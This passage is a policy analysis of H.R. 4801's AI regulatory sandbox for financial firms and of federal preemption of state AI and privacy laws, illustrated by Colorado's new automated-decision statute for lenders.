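The groups wrote that firms could deploy AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". This is an exaggeration, since a firm must name a regulation and offer another way to comply with it. But Woodall points out that a firm could propose an alternative that excludes supervision, and the loose approval standard would make it harder for an agency to refuse.

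The 90 groups also warned that an agency could not rescind a waiver without a court order, even if it found an immediate danger, and that by then the harm would be widespread. They were largely right that the bill's original text required a court order. But a bank regulator could still have issued its own orders against unsafe or unsound practices, which take effect at once in urgent cases. The CFPB would have had fewer options with a nonbank lender.

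The reported bill weakens this objection further by recognizing cease-and-desist orders. Woodall repeats the complaint about court orders in his August brief, although he also discusses the new provision. His criticism of that provision is more persuasive, because an order available only when a test is already causing irreparable harm comes too late for the people it has harmed.

Under the introduced text, a firm could not get a waiver from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Housing Act, because these fair lending laws are statutes. It also could not ask for a waiver of HUD's fair housing regulations, because HUD is not one of the seven agencies. Woodall writes that the reported bill would stop regulators from enforcing statutes too, but his description of the application refers only to regulations.

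Still, the advocates have a point, because Regulation B is itself a fair lending rule and the bill has no exception for civil rights regulations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official CFPB approval, so a lender might use its waiver as a defense if a rejected applicant sued. The sponsors could resolve most of these concerns by adding a sentence that bars waivers of fair lending regulations.

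The groups also complained that firms would not have to tell customers about the AI or ask for their consent, and that customers would have no remedy for errors. The original bill contains no such protections, and Woodall finds none in the new one beyond the optional privacy rules. This is a serious omission for a scheme that tests AI on the public. Even a short notice would let customers know whom to contact if something went wrong.

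### Is an AI-only sandbox technology-neutral?

H.R. 4801 would make a lender's duties depend on its technology, although Hill has said they should be the same whether it uses a quill pen or a machine learning model. A lender with a better way to explain refusals could apply for a waiver if it used an AI model, but not if it used a paper scorecard. As Woodall puts it, "Practices that would be unlawful if initiated by a person would become permissible".

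The bill could also encourage firms to add AI to a product just to qualify for the sandbox. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 law, is broad enough to cover automated credit scoring that lenders already use under the ordinary rules.

This is somewhat at odds with the sponsors' criticism of the SEC's proposed rule on predictive software. Mintz (2025) reports that Rounds said the rule would have placed "sweeping, unclear restrictions" on firms using AI. Gorfine objected that its definition of the technology covered old software. H.R. 4801's definition has a similar problem, though the bill offers firms relief instead of new duties.

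Hill's supporters could reply that existing rules already put AI at a disadvantage in practice, and that a temporary waiver would only remove that disadvantage. Regulators wrote many of these rules with human decisions or simple scorecards in mind, and an examiner may ask far more questions about a new model than about an old one that performs worse.

That is a good argument for waiving rules that burden AI more than other tools. But the bill doesn't require a firm to show that the rule it wants waived burdens AI more. Hill could add that requirement or open the sandbox to any new product, as Britain did. Either change would fit his principle better, and the broader sandbox would still admit every AI project that deserved a test.

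### What earlier sandboxes achieved

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted firms in successive groups. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a study led by Giulio Cornelli of the Bank for International Settlements, could therefore compare firms that had entered with similar firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15 percent more capital after joining, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive.

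These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence about Hill's bill. The study measured outcomes for firms, not for their customers. The regulator chose the entrants, so some of the difference may come from picking promising companies, although the comparison between groups reduces this problem. Part of the benefit seems to have come from reassuring investors, which would matter less to a large American bank. The British sandbox also relied mostly on guidance and limited licenses for new firms, and granted few waivers.

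A closer American precedent is the "no-action letter" that the CFPB sent in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning and data such as applicants' education. The bureau's staff said in the letter that they did not intend to take action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its model. In 2019 the bureau reported, based on Upstart's own analysis, that the model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 percent lower.

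The next year the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted hypothetical applications to Upstart that differed only in the college attended. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's method. Both findings could be true, since a model can help applicants on average and still treat some unfairly. The public learned of the price difference because outsiders knew which company to test, but the reports to Congress under H.R. 4801 would not name the company.

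### The vote and what happens next

The committee approved the bill 33–19 on May 13, 2026. Republicans held 30 of the committee's 54 seats, so at least three Democrats must have voted yes, presumably including Torres and Gottheimer. Most Democrats evidently did not, although the committee approved the AI PLAN Act unanimously the same day. ACA International's description of the vote as strong bipartisan support therefore overstates Democratic backing. Woodall called the bill "a giveaway to Big Tech and big banks" in Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Statement on HFSC Passage of Disastrous AI Sandbox Legislation* (2026).

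The bill has been eligible for a full House vote since June. Rounds's companion bill, S. 2528, went to the Senate Banking Committee in July 2025 with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). Senators also included a version of the sandbox in their July 2026 text of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a large cryptocurrency bill. Woodall notes that this version lacks the House committee's changes, including the language on cease-and-desist orders.

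The bill will expire unless it passes both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Hill could reintroduce it, as he did after the 2024 version lapsed. But Democrats won the House in November 2026, so from January a Democrat will chair the committee and decide whether to take it up.

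## Federal or state rules for AI in finance

Hill wants existing regulators to oversee AI in finance, and many of them work for the states. Congress could override state rules with strict federal rules, weak ones or none, so whether to preempt state rules is a separate question from how much regulation AI needs.

Preemption can take several forms. A federal floor sets minimum requirements that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling stops states from adding stricter ones. A moratorium temporarily bars states from enforcing their AI laws, whether or not Congress replaces them with a federal rule.

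Federal law lets states adopt stricter financial privacy protections in some areas but not in others. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, customers can opt out of having their bank share their data with many outside companies. States may adopt stricter protections than this, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026) explains. A California law, for example, generally requires banks to get the customer's consent first. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act bars some stricter state rules on sharing data within a corporate group, and federal courts used it to strike down part of the same California law.

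### Why finance is a special case

An online lender without a bank charter usually needs a license in each state where it lends, while a software company that sells to hospitals may have no state regulator. The state can examine the lender or revoke its license. State attorneys general can also sue many financial companies under the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Congress could therefore replace state rules with a federal rule and still let state officials enforce it.

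National banks are already exempt from any state consumer law that "prevents or significantly interferes" with their federal powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to apply this test by carefully comparing each case with earlier ones. A national bank may therefore have different duties from another lender that uses the same AI model in the same city.

Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law generally does not override state insurance law unless it specifically concerns insurance. A broad federal AI law might therefore leave state rules on insurers' models in place, even if its sponsors wanted a single national standard.

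### What Hill has said and done

Hill appears to have said very little in public about state AI laws. At the December 2025 hearing he spoke about opportunity and regulatory gaps, and his best-known statements on AI concern federal agencies. His votes and bills are more informative, but some are not good evidence of what he thinks.

On May 22, 2025, Hill voted for the House budget bill, which passed 215–214 and included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, and Hill voted for the revised bill two days later. He was evidently willing to accept a moratorium in a package he supported, but the votes don't show that he wanted one.

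The House moratorium also exempted general laws that treated AI like other systems doing a comparable job. A state could still have enforced an ordinary ban on lending discrimination when the lender used AI. The moratorium probably would not have prevented the Massachusetts attorney general's 2025 settlement with a student loan company.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026), a financial privacy bill that Hill and two other members cosponsored, is better evidence. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on April 21. The bill would limit the data that financial institutions collect to what they reasonably need, and require consent before they collect sensitive data such as biometric information. Institutions would also have to tell customers in general terms how they use AI to collect and process personal data.

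In return, the bill would exempt institutions and data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act from states' own privacy and data security laws, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026). State insurance regulators could still write rules, but only if they were "no more restrictive" than the federal ones. Californians would probably lose the right to be asked before a bank shares their ordinary financial data.

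Hill has defended the bill mostly by describing its benefits to consumers. In a joint statement with Huizenga and Bryan Steil, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy*, he praised the 1999 law as technology-neutral and said people now needed more control over their data. The statement did not mention state law. The two committees were more direct in a joint release, promising to end a "confusing and ineffective privacy patchwork," as PYMNTS reported. At a hearing on March 17, before the bill's introduction, Hill told lawmakers to "use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," according to ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers consider potential changes to data privacy law* (2026). The bill seems broader than that advice suggests, since it would replace every state's privacy rules for banks.

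In the previous Congress, under Patrick McHenry, the committee also approved a privacy bill that would have overridden state law, so this approach did not start with Hill. He does not always want to exclude states, either. He supported the 2025 law on stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to hold a steady value, which lets states supervise smaller issuers if their rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. On both privacy and stablecoins, he accepted state supervision under standards set largely in Washington. He might want the same arrangement for AI in lending, but that is an inference.

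His sandbox bill, H.R. 4801, probably would not displace state law, because its waivers cover federal agencies' regulations. A lender with a waiver could still have to follow state rules on the same loan. This is one reason consumer advocates worry about sandboxes and preemption together. When the National Consumer Law Center (2025) publicized the letter from 64 groups against H.R. 4801, it said President Trump's plan to block state AI laws made the issue more urgent. If the federal government waived its own rules and overrode the states', borrowers could lose both sets of protections.

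### Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed his executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In March 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework, in which it asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but leave states their general powers to police fraud and protect children. The White House also favored sandboxes and existing regulators over a new AI agency, which is close to Hill's position on finance.

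In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were still passing AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

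The most relevant proposal in Congress is the draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. Congress has not enacted the draft, which would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

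In July the Trump administration made a separate proposal aimed at state AI laws it considered ideological. It singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," although Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed that law.

### A lender in Colorado

Suppose an online lender without a bank charter buys an AI model from a developer and uses it to decide on personal loans in Colorado. In December 2026, the lender rejects an applicant.

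The lender must already follow Colorado's licensing and consumer credit rules and its general laws against deception and discrimination, and federal law requires it to explain a refusal. But no Colorado law specific to AI decisions governs this one yet. The state's 2024 AI Act never took effect, and its replacement covers only decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the Colorado Privacy Act regulates automated profiling in lending, but that act generally exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

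If the lender rejects the applicant in January instead, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require it to do more. Before an automated system influences the decision, the lender must give notice that it uses one. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information, including the sources of the data. The applicant can correct factual errors in that data, but he can't demand a different score. He can also ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable," by a trained person with the authority to reverse the decision.

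The new law is less demanding than the old one in most respects. It drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for annual impact assessments. But Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* notes that the law also drops an exemption for banks and credit unions whose regulators already imposed similar requirements.

Lenders will be able to use a notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to meet Colorado's notice requirement too, if it also contains what Colorado requires. A lender whose federal notice duties had been modified in a sandbox might have trouble doing this, because the notice must comply with the federal rules.

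Enforcement is uncertain. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and a federal court barred the attorney general from pursuing violations of that law or its replacement that occur before, or within 14 days after, the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so if the court has not ruled by January, a lender could ignore them for a while without penalty.

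Even without the lawsuit, lenders would get some leeway. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. His office has also promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind later decisions. The objection is fair, especially since the attorney general, Phil Weiser, leaves office in January. Banking groups were among those asking for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

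The federal proposals would affect Colorado's rules differently. These are the likely results, though courts would have to settle the details.

| Colorado rule | House moratorium of 2025 | Great American AI Act draft | GUARD Financial Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bans on discrimination and deception | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Notice and explanation of an automated decision | Blocked | Survive | Partly at risk |
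| Right to correct data | Blocked | Survives | At risk |
| Human review | Blocked | Survives | Survives |
| Developer's duty to give lenders information about a model | Blocked | At risk | Survives |

The Great American AI Act draft should leave the lender's own duties in place, because they concern the use of a model and the draft would bar laws aimed at model development. The developer's duties are more likely to be barred. Colorado will require developers to tell lenders what kinds of data they trained a model on, as far as they know, and what its limitations are. A developer could argue that this requirement regulates development.

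If that argument succeeded, rejected loan applicants could also get much less useful information from lenders. The statute would still require a lender to tell them about the model and its data, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information.

Hill's privacy bill, the GUARD Act, might affect this lender more than the AI draft would. Colorado's right to correct data looks like a privacy rule, and its procedure comes from the state's privacy act, so the lender could argue that the federal ceiling displaces it. The GUARD Act would let customers see their data and former customers delete theirs, but the committee's summary lists no general right to correct it. An applicant rejected because of a wrong income figure would have to rely on other legal rights, such as the right to dispute errors in a credit report. That right might not help if the lender got the figure from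 another source.

Colorado's new law is also closer to Hill's principle of technology neutrality than its predecessor was. It covers technology that computes scores or recommendations from personal data, so an old-fashioned automated scorecard can trigger the same duties as a machine learning model. The law still isn't fully neutral, because a loan officer who decides without such a system owes the applicant none of these duties.

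### One standard or fifty

At the committee's December 2025 hearing, the property company Zillow argued for one national standard. Zillow also makes mortgage loans, so it has a direct interest in how states regulate lenders. Without a single standard, a lender that operates nationally might need different notices and review procedures in each state, and might have to build its model around the strictest one. Large companies can afford lawyers to keep track of the differences, but a small lender may stay out of a state instead.

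This is a good argument for a federal rule that does the same job as the state rules it replaces, but a weak one for a moratorium without a federal rule, which would reduce the number of standards by leaving some borrowers with none. Lenders already deal with state licensing and consumer laws, so an extra notice in Colorado is a smaller burden for them than for a company new to state regulation.

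J.B. Branch of Public Citizen took the other side at the same hearing, urging the House Financial Services Committee to reject large technology companies' efforts to roll back state AI protections in the name of innovation. His group argues that states have acted while Congress has waited. That argument has become more persuasive in lending because the federal government has cut back the CFPB and given up much of its enforcement against disparate impact.

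Colorado gives Branch's side mixed support. Its legislature passed a law so complicated that the governor asked for changes as he signed it. The legislature replaced the law before it took effect, after companies had spent two years preparing for it. But the state corrected its mistake in two years, while Congress has not substantially rewritten the federal financial privacy law since 1999.

That difference in speed is the best reason to worry about a permanent ceiling. At the March privacy hearing, one witness warned that preemption would freeze the law and prevent states from responding to new technology. Committee Democrats share the concern about preemption, according to IAPP's *The federal plan to modernize and preempt financial privacy rules*. Waters has a local reason to care because California's consent rule is among the protections at stake. Her vote against the 2025 budget bill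 is no better evidence of her view of the moratorium than Hill's vote is of his, since every other House Democrat who voted also opposed the bill.

The disagreement partly crosses party lines. Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the June draft. Senator Mike Moore's *NCSL Urges Congress to Maintain States’ Rights to Regulate Banks, Lenders* (2026) reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures sent Hill and Waters a bipartisan letter opposing the privacy bill's preemption clause. Republican state legislators may favor light regulation but still oppose Congress taking away their power to decide.

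Hill could answer much of this objection by giving the privacy bill's ceiling an expiration date, just as the June draft limits its bar to three years. Banks would have a uniform rule for long enough to build their systems around it. If Congress then failed to update the rule, it would become a minimum again, and states could set stricter ones.
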